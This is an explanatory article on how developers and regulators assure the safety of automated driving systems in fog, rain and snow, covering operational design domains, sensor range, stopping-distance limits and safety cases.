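# Safety assurance of automated driving systems in bad weather and with degraded sensors

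## Automated driving, its sensors and the meaning of "safe enough"

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without human supervision. It perceives the road only through its sensors, and rain, fog, snow, low sun and dirt all reduce what those sensors detect. Safety assurance is the work by which developers show, and regulators check, that the vehicle remains safe enough in these conditions or stops driving before it becomes unsafe.

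Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a dual carriageway when it runs into fog. Its brakes take half a second to act and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second, a plausible figure for firm braking on a wet road, so it needs 75 metres to stop. In clear air, its sensors can detect a stationary car from much further away than that. If the fog reduces that range to 30 metres, the taxi can stop in time only if it is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) or less.

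The vehicle's software now has to detect that its sensing range has shrunk, which is hard because an object that the sensors miss leaves no trace in the data. It has to choose a new speed, although the human drivers behind may not be slowing down, and then decide whether to carry on slowly, leave at the next exit or stop where it is. The company that operates the taxi must decide whether to call in its other cars, whose weather report to trust, and when to send the cars out again. The regulator's main decision, months earlier, was whether to allow this vehicle on this road in fog, and on what evidence.

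### The driving task, and who has to notice

Engineers call the taxi's job the dynamic driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of guidance for new United Nations rules, defines it as the "real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". These include steering, braking and accelerating, as well as watching the road and responding to what appears there. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an early edition of the engineering standard that most of the field's vocabulary comes from, excludes decisions about "whether, when and where to travel". The choice not to set out in fog is therefore outside the driving task, and someone has to take responsibility for it separately.

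The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts vehicle features into six levels.

| Level | Name | Who watches the road | Who acts when the feature reaches its limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Human | Human |
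| 3 | Conditional driving automation | ADS | Human, on request; in some systems the ADS |
| 4 | High driving automation | ADS | ADS |
| 5 | Full driving automation | ADS | ADS |

A Level 4 system drives only within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated road, speed, weather and light conditions its developer designed it for. A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

For bad weather, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature may steer and brake for hours, but it is driver assistance, and the human remains the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the SAE standard, treats anyone who is supposed to be paying attention as still driving. The human therefore has to notice when the feature's sensing has failed, which is difficult because the driver looks through the windscreen and does not see what the camera sees.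 NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla, concerns nine crashes of cars running the company's Full Self-Driving software, which is a partial automation system despite its name. According to the letter, the drivers "may have been unaware" that the car had met conditions that impaired its detection of hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The conditions at issue are glare, fog and airborne dust, which are all common.

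*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) reports tests of Level 2 cars of that time in rain, snow, ice and sun glare under controlled conditions. Performance varied a great deal from one car to another. Drivers therefore could not easily learn the systems' limits by experience, because habits formed in one model would have been a poor guide to the next.

At Level 3, the ADS monitors the driving environment. The human may look away but must be ready to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a snowstorm beginning, when the system may alert the human to resume driving. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces the SAE standard's table of roles, lists responding in time to requests to intervene and to vehicle failures as the duties of this "fallback-ready user", but does not list watching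 the weather.

A handover takes time, and the car must drive safely until it ends. Section 7 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* obliges ministers to require, as far as is practicable, that the vehicle continue to travel safely and legally until the end of the handover period, and that it cope safely if the person never responds. In thickening fog, the system therefore has to alert the person while it can still sense enough to drive for the whole period. At Level 4 there is nobody to alert, so the ADS must detect the loss of sensing and deal with it itself.

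### What the sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of light arriving from each direction. Software can use a single image to read a sign or follow a lane marking, but it has to infer distance because the image does not measure it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. A pulse that returns after *t* seconds has hit something at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so an echo after 400 nanoseconds puts the object 60 metres away. Many thousands of echoes form a three-dimensional point cloud. Radar measures distance with radio waves, and the echo's frequency shift also gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding, but radar resolves shapes much more coarsely than lidar. Ultrasonic sensors time pulses of sound over a few metres and are mostly used for parking. Few developers use exactly the same mix of sensors, and Tesla moved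 to cameras alone in 2021.

Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects and a map of free space, which the vehicle uses to plan. Free space is the road surface on which the vehicle can drive without hitting anything. Neural networks detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians and estimate each one's position, size and speed, with a confidence score for its classification. Other software tracks each object over time and combines the evidence from the different sensors.

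Bad weather most seriously affects an automated driving system's map of free space. When a lidar pulse returns no echo, the road ahead may be empty, or fog may have scattered the pulse before it reached a stopped lorry. Software that treats both cases as free space will steer the car into the lorry. Well-designed software keeps a separate category for space it has not observed, but in thick fog nearly everything ahead falls into that category. Measurements are needed to establish how far each sensor's range drops in different kinds of weather.

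### Fallback, minimal risk condition and degraded mode

Fallback is the response when the ADS can no longer drive as intended, because a component has failed or the vehicle is leaving its ODD. A human performs it in some Level 3 systems, and the ADS performs it in all others.

A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a standstill, that a fallback is meant to reach. Its name in the 2026 UN rules is "mitigated risk condition".

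In degraded mode, a vehicle that has lost part of its sensing keeps driving under tighter limits, such as a lower speed. The developer has to show that the remaining sensors are good enough for driving within those limits.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) follows the SAE standard in describing a minimal risk condition as one that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not be completed. Many states meet this definition, not only the one with the least risk. Under the UN guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, but the examples of where to stop include its own lane, the shoulder, a motorway exit and the nearest parking spot. In fog, these places differ greatly in risk, because the next driver may see a car stopped in a live lane too late.

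The minimal risk condition a vehicle can reach depends on which capabilities it has lost. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull on to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might have to stop at once. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* concludes that an ADS needs a hierarchy of these conditions, rather than just one, to match the different ways its systems can degrade.

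### What counts as safe enough

No vehicle is free of risk, so each of these responses has to meet some standard short of perfection. Several such standards are in use, and they are not equivalent. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) points out that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of "safety" and "risk" to set expectations of one another. The UN rules combine two standards. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and its driving must match or exceed that of a competent human (UN News, June 2026).

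Unreasonable risk is risk that people judge unacceptable by the standards of their society. The definition sets no numerical limit. Its advantage is that engineers can apply it to one hazard at a time. For example, they can ask whether the risk of hitting a stopped car in fog is acceptable without first adding up the risks of every other kind of crash. But engineers usually calculate risk from how severe the harm would be and how often the situation arises. If fog is rare on the taxi's routes, its rarity lowers the calculated risk, so a serious weakness may seem tolerable.

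The positive risk balance standard compares automated systems with human drivers. The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. Technically unavoidable risks do not rule out licensing if the balance is "fundamentally positive". The standard concerns total harm and does not specify which human drivers to compare against. The average driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

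Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without the vehicles. These provisions were not yet in force in June 2026, when the government published a draft of the principles for comment in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026).

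The consultation document records a long argument over this standard. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had earlier proposed three candidates: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed on little except that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. In the latest round, some called "careful and competent" unambitious for machines that do not tire, while developers objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. The department kept the careful and competent driver as its standard and proposes to judge vehicles against it by their behaviour rather than by a target number of collisions. This is partly because deployments in Britain will be too small for some years to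 yield statistically significant figures, and because collision counts are available only after the decision to authorise.

A behavioural standard gives some guidance on fog, where a careful driver slows until the car can stop within the visible distance, or postpones the journey. It is less helpful when conditions impair the machine but would not impair a human. Wet snow can cover a roof-mounted lidar while a person behind a wiped windscreen still sees well enough, and the ADS then has to match that unimpaired driver.

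### Safe on average, unsafe in fog

An overall crash rate is the average of the crash rates in each condition, weighted by the share of miles driven in that condition. A condition with a tiny share of the miles therefore has little effect on the overall rate. The invented figures below illustrate this over 100 million miles.

| | 98 million clear miles | 2 million fog miles | Total crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
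| Human drivers | 2 per million miles: 196 crashes | 4 per million miles: 8 crashes | 204 |
| ADS | 1 per million miles: 98 crashes | 20 per million miles: 40 crashes | 138 |

The ADS has about a third fewer crashes overall and would comfortably pass a test of positive risk balance, but in fog it crashes five times as often as the human drivers. Its rate in fog could rise to 53 crashes per million miles, thirteen times the human rate, before its total number of crashes equalled theirs.

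Whether this matters is partly an ethical question. Someone who cares only about the number of people hurt might accept the trade and license the vehicle as it stands. But the trade is rarely necessary, because the operator could keep the vehicle out of the fog and avoid the 40 crashes as well. Bad weather is also a significant problem for human drivers. Neumeister and Pape cite US government figures linking it to more than one in five crashes.

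On paper, the UK Act blocks the trade. Section 1 ties the test of whether a vehicle can drive itself safely to the "location and circumstances" of the intended travel, and allows a vehicle to pass in some circumstances and fail in others. Section 4 requires each authorisation to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passed. On a plain reading, a vehicle like the one in the table could be authorised for clear weather but not for fog. Draft principle 6 in the consultation applies a similar idea to groups of road users, and warns against a disproportionate increase in risk to any of them.

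### Two strategies

A developer can either prove that the vehicle is safe in fog or put fog outside the ODD and prove that the vehicle will not drive in it. Evidence that it is safe in fog would include measurements of what the sensors still detect, tests of how the software performs, and eventually a record of driving in fog. The British draft covers both approaches. Principle 4 would have self-driving vehicles adapt to road and weather conditions, and principle 9 would have them operate only within their design limits, with a strategy ready for when they risk exceeding them.

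Before a trip begins, it is probably easier to make a safety case for avoiding fog than for driving in it, given a good forecast and a clear rule about who reads it. Neumeister and Pape found in 2019 that even this still needed to be worked out, and called for someone to be responsible for determining whether current and forecast conditions fall within a vehicle's ODD. Fog that forms during a trip is harder to deal with. The taxi on the dual carriageway is already in the fog by the time its software can recognise it, and must still slow down, find a place to stop and get there using whatever its sensors can detect. Its developer may never claim that it can drive in fog, but will still need evidence that it can drive far enough in fog to reach a stopping place.

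## The operational design domain and how a weather limit is set

A developer who wants to keep a driverless taxi out of fog has to write down how much fog is too much, and that limit is part of the taxi's operational design domain (ODD). ASAM, an association that writes data standards for vehicle development and testing, quotes the 2021 edition of SAE's J3016, which defines the ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

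SAE's definition of an ODD covers the conditions a system is designed for, so including heavy rain in an ODD does not show that the system can drive safely in it. Designing for a condition is easily confused with being able to handle it. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a British specification known as PAS 1883, adopts SAE's definition in its list of terms, but its introduction describes the ODD as the environment in which the system can drive safely. A developer can change a system's stated purpose by editing a document, but needs tests to show that the system drives safely in the conditions listed.

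### The ODD and the real world

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), ISO 34503, uses separate terms for the conditions a vehicle is designed for and the conditions it meets. An operational domain is any set of operating conditions, real or artificial. The target operational domain is the set the vehicle can expect where its operator deploys it, and the current operational domain is the set it faces at a given moment.

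A taxi service might operate in a city with twenty foggy mornings a year, when visibility can fall as low as 50 metres. All twenty mornings belong to the target domain. If the developer built the taxi for visibility of 100 metres or more, the ODD excludes the mornings when visibility is lower than that. On one of those mornings, the current domain might be 80 metres of visibility on a wet road, which puts the taxi outside its ODD even though it is still on its usual streets.

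ISO's text is a little confusing about whether the target domain or the ODD should be larger. ISO first says that the target domain will often contain more than the ODD, then that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the whole target domain. The second statement makes sense if a city requires every vehicle to handle its conditions. The first is more realistic for weather, since an operator can choose its streets but not the climate. ISO says that a developer whose ODD is smaller than the target domain needs measures to reduce the risk, including a fallback for when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

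People often use these terms loosely. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames ambiguous definitions for many misunderstandings and proposes a formal one. At an ASAM seminar in 2026, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, the Volkswagen engineer Andreas Richter complained that the industry still confuses the ODD with the service area and test scenarios. ASAM also objects to the phrase "multiple ODDs". A motorway feature that works by day and night has one ODD covering both. The same car's parking feature has its own ODD, which might allow rain that the motorway feature cannot handle.

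### How the taxonomies describe weather

A taxonomy gives developers a common list of conditions to include or exclude. BSI's taxonomy has three branches: scenery (roads, junctions and other things that do not move), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's lexicon (AVSC, 2020) covers similar conditions for American Level 4 fleets. Their descriptions of bad weather are below, with AVSC's rainfall converted to millimetres.

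| Condition | BSI | AVSC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, in mm per hour | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.5 to 7.6; heavy: 7.6 to 50; violent: 50 to 100; cloudburst: above 100 | Light: below 2.5; moderate: 2.6 to 7.6; heavy: above 7.6 |
| Fog | Optical range in metres, without classes | Five severities, from visibility above 1,609 m down to 61 m or less |
| Snowfall, by visibility | Light: above 1 km; moderate: 0.5 to 1 km; heavy: below 0.5 km | The same three classes |
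| Light | Day: above 2,000 lux; night: below 1 lux; low ambient light in between | Typical levels, such as 10,752 lux in full daylight, 1,075 on an overcast day and 0.108 under a full moon |
| Road surface | Wet, standing water, flooded, icy, snow, mirage, contamination | Dry, damp, wet, snow-covered, icy, sand and gravel, leaves |

These classes help people communicate, but most are too coarse to serve as limits. AVSC puts every visibility from 61 metres down to zero in one class of fog, and a vehicle that can drive at a useful speed at the top of that range cannot drive at all at the bottom. The highest rainfall rate in BSI's heavy rain class is more than six times the lowest. The two sets of classes also disagree. A typical overcast day in AVSC's table is too dark to meet BSI's threshold for daytime, so a developer who promises "daytime only" needs to say which definition it is using.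 A developer can also commit to more than it intended by using a broad label. Under BSI's rules, anyone who specifies a broad attribute must comply with everything beneath it, so an ODD that allows "rainfall" without further limits includes cloudbursts.

Both taxonomies grade snowfall by how far a person can see. BSI explains that snowfall rates are hard to measure and the effect on a vehicle may depend more on how quickly snow builds up on surfaces. Wet snow that sticks to a lidar could therefore be worse than a heavier fall of dry snow, even though the taxonomies grade it as lighter.

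Fog has a physical measure, meteorological optical range, but it does not describe what a sensor detects. BSI defines it as the distance over which fog reduces a lamp's beam to 5% of its original strength. If the fraction of light left after *x* metres is e^(−σx), the optical range is ln 20/σ, or about 3/σ. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. If the optical range is 100 metres and the pulse fades at the same rate as the lamp's light, a pulse reflected from a car 50 metres away loses 95% of its strength to the fog alone, and one reflected from a car 100 metres away loses 99.75%. Most lidars use infrared light, which may fade at a different rate, and BSI cautions that visibility applies directly only to sensors working at wavelengths people can see. The developer therefore needs measurements of the sensor in fog to work out its detection range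 from a visibility limit.

ISO 34503 draws on the British taxonomy and adds rules for writing an ODD, including how to state inclusions, exclusions and conditions. BSI withdrew the 2020 specification in March 2025, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. ASAM's OpenODD is a set of formats that let a computer read an ODD, so test engineers can check automatically whether a simulated scenario or a recorded drive falls inside it. This requires every condition to have a yes-or-no boundary, which a phrase like "reasonable visibility" does not provide.

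### Deriving a limit from stopping distance

The taxi on the dual carriageway had to be able to stop within its detection range, and the same requirement gives a limit for any vehicle and road surface. Let *v* be the vehicle's speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the rate at which they slow it, and *d* the detection range. During the delay the vehicle travels *vt*. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The vehicle stops in time if

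*v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second every second (4 m/s²), a vehicle at 20 m/s travels 10 metres before it starts to brake and 50 metres while braking. It needs a detection range of 60 metres. Solving the inequality for speed gives the highest speed that a given range allows:

*v* = −*a·t* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a·d*)

If fog cuts the detection range to 40 metres, the highest safe speed is 16 m/s. On snow, the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 2 m/s², which would lower the highest safe speed for the same range to about 11.7 m/s.

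| Detection range | Highest speed on a wet road (4 m/s²) | Highest speed on snow (2 m/s²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 26.4 m/s (95 km/h) | 19.0 m/s (68 km/h) |
| 60 m | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| 40 m | 16.0 m/s (58 km/h) | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) |
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) | 8.0 m/s (29 km/h) |

To set a weather limit, the developer first decides how slowly the taxi may drive before it becomes a hazard to the traffic behind. Suppose this minimum speed is 16 m/s, which requires a detection range of 40 metres, and track tests show that the sensors detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at half the optical range. The taxi can then operate in fog only if the optical range is at least 80 metres, and a cautious developer might set the limit at 100 to allow for measurement error. Because the minimum speed is a judgement about traffic, two developers with identical sensors could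 reasonably publish different limits.

Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, start from UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping and requires a forward detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h. In a driving simulator, they measured the range of a camera alone and of a camera with lidar, by day and on an unlit night. Both set-ups reached 204.8 metres by day. At night the camera alone reached 135.0 metres and the camera with lidar 193.4. Because the camera-only car failed the requirement at night, they added a clause to its ODD that excludes night driving at speeds up to 130 km/h.

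That clause excludes more than it needs to. Stopping from 130 km/h within 150 metres, after a half-second delay, requires braking at about 4.9 m/s². With the same brakes and a range of 135 metres, the car could still stop from roughly 120 km/h, so a lower speed limit at night would have been enough. On snow, braking at 2 m/s², a car travelling at 130 km/h needs 344 metres to stop, so meeting the regulation's 150-metre requirement would not allow it to stop in time. The simulated ranges come from one village scene, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about real cameras.

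### What stopping distance leaves out

The formula assumes that detection happens at a fixed distance, but a sensor may register a few echoes from a pedestrian long before the software identifies them as something to brake for. If fog delays that identification by a second, the delay in the formula rises from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the highest speed for a 40-metre range falls from 16 to 12.9 m/s. Detection range also varies from one object to the next. If a developer uses the average range for *d*, a vehicle travelling at the calculated maximum speed will fail to stop in time for roughly half of the objects that come into view ahead.

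Downhill slopes matter more on snow than on a dry road. A 5% downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², a quarter of what the vehicle can achieve on level snow, and lowers the speed limit for a 40-metre range from 11.7 to 10.3 m/s.

More seriously, the formula assumes that the obstacle is standing still. An oncoming car in the taxi's lane uses up some of the same 40 metres. At a junction, driving more slowly may not help. Suppose the taxi needs six seconds to turn across a road where cars travel at 15 m/s. It has to detect those cars 90 metres away, however slowly it approaches the junction. In fog that cuts detection to 40 metres, the taxi could drive along the road at 16 m/s but could not safely make the turn. An ODD based only on stopping distance would still allow a route that includes the turn.

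### Why the limit is hard to write down

The limit on one condition can depend on another. BSI gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain, and notes that such a rule is hard to express in a simple checklist. It also asks developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. AVSC's three rates of rain, five severities of fog, ten light levels and seven road surfaces can be combined in 1,050 ways, even without wind, snowfall or speed. Many of those combinations would never occur, but a developer cannot test each of the rest separately.

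The vehicle may also be unable to measure the conditions in its own ODD. According to AVSC, a vehicle whose ODD refers to "moderate rain" need not monitor rainfall. The phrase is a proxy for how much the rain obscures the vehicle's sensors, and gives the public a rough idea of when the service will run. But AVSC also expects a Level 4 vehicle to stay within its ODD, so it wants the ODD written in terms the vehicle can identify or infer. A developer can meet both needs by keeping two versions, a readable one for passengers and a technical one for the software. After a crash, an investigator will want to know whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, but AVSC warns that its human-readable terms may not be suitable for judging how the vehicle should have behaved. Road grip is a particular problem, because neither people nor vision systems can easily distinguish black ice.

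Rainfall also varies over seconds and tens of metres, according to BSI, so a limit in millimetres per hour needs an averaging time and area. Rain that falls at 40 mm/h for fifteen seconds and then stops for forty-five averages 10 mm/h over the minute. A vehicle with a limit of 10 mm/h would comply on that average, even though it drove through rain four times as heavy. A weather radar that averages over a square kilometre can miss the shower entirely. According to its scope, BSI's newer guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe rain and wind over space and time.

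The older specification shows how easily these details go missing. One of its examples is the ODD of the Capri project, an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The written version allows rain up to 10 mm/h but gives no averaging time or area, although the specification requires both. The ODD's checklist accepts snow and standing water only in small depths, but the written version omits the depth restriction. Water depth matters because flooded roads later led to a recall at Waymo.

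The written version also lists wind, rain, snow and light, but does not mention fog. Whether the vehicle may drive in fog then depends on the rule for unlisted conditions. A permissive rule lets it drive in anything the ODD does not exclude, while a restrictive rule lets it drive only in what the ODD includes. The restrictive rule is safer for weather, because nobody can list every hazard in advance. ASAM accepts this limit and asks only for completeness relative to a chosen taxonomy, which means that the ODD must address every condition in the taxonomy. A developer can meet that standard and still miss a hazard that the taxonomy's compilers never thought of.

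### Limits that change during the drive

An ODD describes conditions outside the vehicle, but slush on a lidar can remove much of the vehicle's sensing range even when the road and weather are exactly as the designers expected. Colwell and colleagues (2018) proposed a restricted operational domain for this situation, which is the part of the ODD in which the vehicle can still drive in its current state. The software shrinks this domain whenever a component degrades.

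The simulated ranges that Eichenseer and colleagues measured show how this might work. If the lidar fails by day, the camera still reaches 204.8 metres, so the failure need not change the restricted domain. If the lidar fails at night, range drops from 193.4 to 135.0 metres, and the vehicle has to slow to about 120 km/h or stop using that road. The restriction depends on both the fault and the surroundings, so the developer has to work out restrictions for many combinations beforehand. The vehicle must also detect that its lidar has failed.

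Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) divided the ODD in advance into micro-ODDs, or µ-ODDs, which are small regions with their own assumptions, for example about tyre grip. The vehicle then does not have to drive for the worst case all year. Without the division, a taxi with a detection range of 40 metres would have to keep to 11.7 m/s in July in case there was snow. With separate µ-ODDs, it can drive at 16 m/s on wet roads and 11.7 m/s on snow, and engineers can prove that it will stop in each.

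The proof holds only while the vehicle is in the µ-ODD whose assumptions it is using. For example, the taxi might be driving at 16 m/s under its wet-road assumptions when it reaches a shaded bridge with compacted snow. If it then detects a stopped car 40 metres ahead and brakes, it will slow at 2 m/s² instead of 4. It will need 72 metres to stop, so it will hit the car at about 11 m/s (41 km/h). Dividing the ODD moves the uncertainty from the braking calculation to the decision about when to switch µ-ODDs, which the developer can at least study separately.

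### Leaving room to stop

A weather limit must also leave a margin for the fallback. A vehicle leaving its ODD is by definition entering conditions it was not built for, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) observe in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. Under the ISO standard, the vehicle should at this point begin a handover or a minimal risk manoeuvre, the drive to a minimal risk condition. SAE's standard is slightly less strict and accepts brief operation outside the ODD when the weather suddenly worsens.

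Brettin and colleagues propose setting the border of the operational design domain according to whether the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. They developed the idea for vehicles with a remote driver, who might lose the connection halfway through a construction site, but it also applies to weather. Suppose the nearest safe place to stop is a lay-by a minute away, and fog can reduce the detection range from 40 metres to 25 in that minute. The taxi would have to slow from 16 to about 12 m/s on the way. A border at 40 metres is defensible if the taxi can do that and still recognise the lay-by. If it needs 40 metres of range to find the lay-by, the border has to be set at a longer detection range. A remote driver would be of limited help, because they would see the same fog through the same cameras.

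### The limits that operators declare

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has been working to extend its service to snowy conditions. *Creating an all weather driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions and distinguishes icy streets, ploughed roads, tyre tracks, light dustings, falling snow and slush. That distance is equivalent to less than 0.1% of the 100 million fully autonomous miles that Waymo cites as its wider experience. The same system already drives in San Francisco's fog.

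In November 2025, Waymo's company bulletin *From the road* (2025) announced the first drives in Minneapolis and listed winter testing in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, the Sierra Nevada and upstate New York. It also said that sensor-cleaning equipment on the newest vehicles helped keep them running in snow and ice. The following February, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) said the system was still being validated in some of the country's snowiest cities. By 8 July, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) listed Denver among four cities where cars would soon drive with nobody behind the wheel, carrying employees first.

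The cars had had little practice with winter weather in Denver. Westword, a local newspaper, reported that they arrived in September and that the following winter was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century. Waymo's spokesperson replied that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. This is a fair point about training but weaker evidence for a limit. AVSC recommends building an ODD from particular mapped routes and their local weather, and Waymo cannot learn from snowy miles in Michigan which streets Denver ploughs last. Waymo's categories of winter road also do not set a threshold, because a "slushy street" might have one centimetre of slush or ten.

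Level 3 carmakers have generally declared tighter weather limits. California's 2023 permit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot allowed the system on certain highways in daylight, at up to 40 mph. It excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and any other weather found to affect the system's performance. Waymo says it aims to operate in far more kinds of weather, even though its cars have no driver to take over. This is probably because a taxi service that stops for every storm loses customers when they most want a ride, whereas a car owner can still drive home in the rain.

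The Capri trial's limits are the easiest of the three to check because they include numbers for rain and wind. The trial ran off-road in a park, where suspending the service in a downpour would have caused very little disruption.

### Can an ODD be too narrow to mean anything?

A sceptic could object that this approach lets developers choose the conditions under which their vehicles are judged. A company could restrict its vehicle to dry roads and daylight, prove that it is safe there, and advertise it as safe. If the vehicle crashed in a shower, the company could say that it had been outside its ODD. AVSC's account of the ODD partly supports this objection, because manufacturers define their own ODD and, in AVSC's view, an outside tester cannot fully determine it by experiment.

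A safety claim limited to certain conditions may still be true and useful. If a shuttle is safe only on dry afternoons, passengers can decide whether that service is worth having. The company is wrong if it advertises the shuttle as safe in other conditions.

A narrow ODD also increases the number of fallbacks. Consider an invented example in which a fleet of 100 taxis serves a city where rain begins 150 times a year during service hours, and ten of those showers are heavy. If every shower catches every taxi on the road, an ODD that excludes all rain requires 15,000 fallbacks a year, while one that excludes only heavy rain requires 1,000. If one fallback in 10,000 ends in a collision, the narrower ODD leads to 1.5 collisions a year and the wider one to 0.1. The true difference might be smaller, because stopping in light rain ought to be easier than stopping in a downpour. Still, a developer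 who excludes all rain has to show that its cars can repeatedly get off the road in rain, and it remains responsible for crashes that happen when they do.

This reply depends on the limit being clear. An exclusion for "any weather found to affect performance", like the one in the Californian permit, is a sensible instruction to stop driving, but as part of a safety claim it is nearly circular, because a crash in bad weather is itself good evidence that the weather affected performance. The sceptic is right about limits of that kind. But if the limit is 10 mm/h, with an averaging time and a stated place of measurement, an investigator can compare it with the rainfall at the time of the crash and determine whether the vehicle should have coped or should already have stopped.

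## The safety case for driving in bad weather

Before an automated taxi that is limited to rain of up to 10 mm/h carries anyone, its developer has to show that the limit is right and that the taxi will keep to it. Developers set out this reasoning in a safety case. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* quotes a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for dry roads in Texas therefore does little to show that a system is safe in Denver's snow.

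A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A claim is a statement about the vehicle that could be false, and evidence is a measurement, test result or record that helps show whether it is true. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, wrote in a conference paper that evidence without a claim is "simply trivia" and that a claim without evidence is baseless.

Suppose a lidar detects a test dummy at 70 metres in heavy rain. This supports a claim of safety only if the taxi can stop within 70 metres, the dummy was as hard to detect as a real pedestrian in dark clothes, and the lidars on the fleet work as well as the one on the test track. Once the developer writes out the argument, a reviewer can find and challenge these assumptions.

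Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, sub-claims branch off below it, and each branch ends in evidence. Separate boxes record the context in which the claims hold. For bad weather, the most important context is the operational design domain (ODD), because a claim that is true in light rain may be false in heavy rain.

### An argument about rain and lidar range

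Suppose the taxi drives at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h) on wet roads, needs a detection range of 60 metres to stop at that speed, and relies mainly on its lidar for that range. Part of its safety case has to deal with rain that shortens the lidar's range.

The top claim is that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk when rain reduces its lidar range. The context is the taxi's ODD, its hardware and software versions, and the developer's criterion for unreasonable risk. The argument then follows events in order and needs a sub-claim for each stage. The developer sets a minimum range, the range falls towards that minimum in the rain, the taxi reacts, and it ends up driving slowly or standing still.

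| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | A finding that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit is right: with at least the minimum range for its speed, the taxi can avoid anything it is reasonably likely to meet | Lidar measurements in rain with dark, poorly reflecting targets; braking tests on wet roads; an analysis of manoeuvres that need more range than stopping does | In rain that the limit allows, the lidar first detects a pedestrian in a black raincoat at 45 metres |
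| The taxi detects the limit: it recognises that its range is approaching the minimum | Comparisons of the taxi's estimate of its range with independent measurements, in rain, in spray and with water on the lidar's window; counts of missed and false alarms | The taxi estimates its range at 80 metres on an empty road, but loses a test target at 50 |
| The taxi responds in time: it slows down or begins a fallback before it is too fast for its range | Timed track tests and simulations that use the fastest losses of range in recorded weather | A cloudburst halves the range before the taxi begins to slow |
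| The response is safe: slowing down, driving on in degraded mode and stopping create no unreasonable risk of their own | Tests and simulations with traffic behind the taxi; a survey of stopping places on every route; records of how often fallbacks succeed | The only stopping place for 3 km is a live lane just beyond a bend |

A single limit may not suit every situation. *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of AI driving models under artificial sensor noise, found that one noise limit for all driving was too cautious in four of the six scenarios tested. It recommends also considering the share of failures that are severe, because two kinds of noise can push a vehicle off its path by the same average amount while one causes many more dangerous errors. The taxi's developer might allow more rain on a straight road than at a junction, and would need to check how severe the misses are as well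 as how common.

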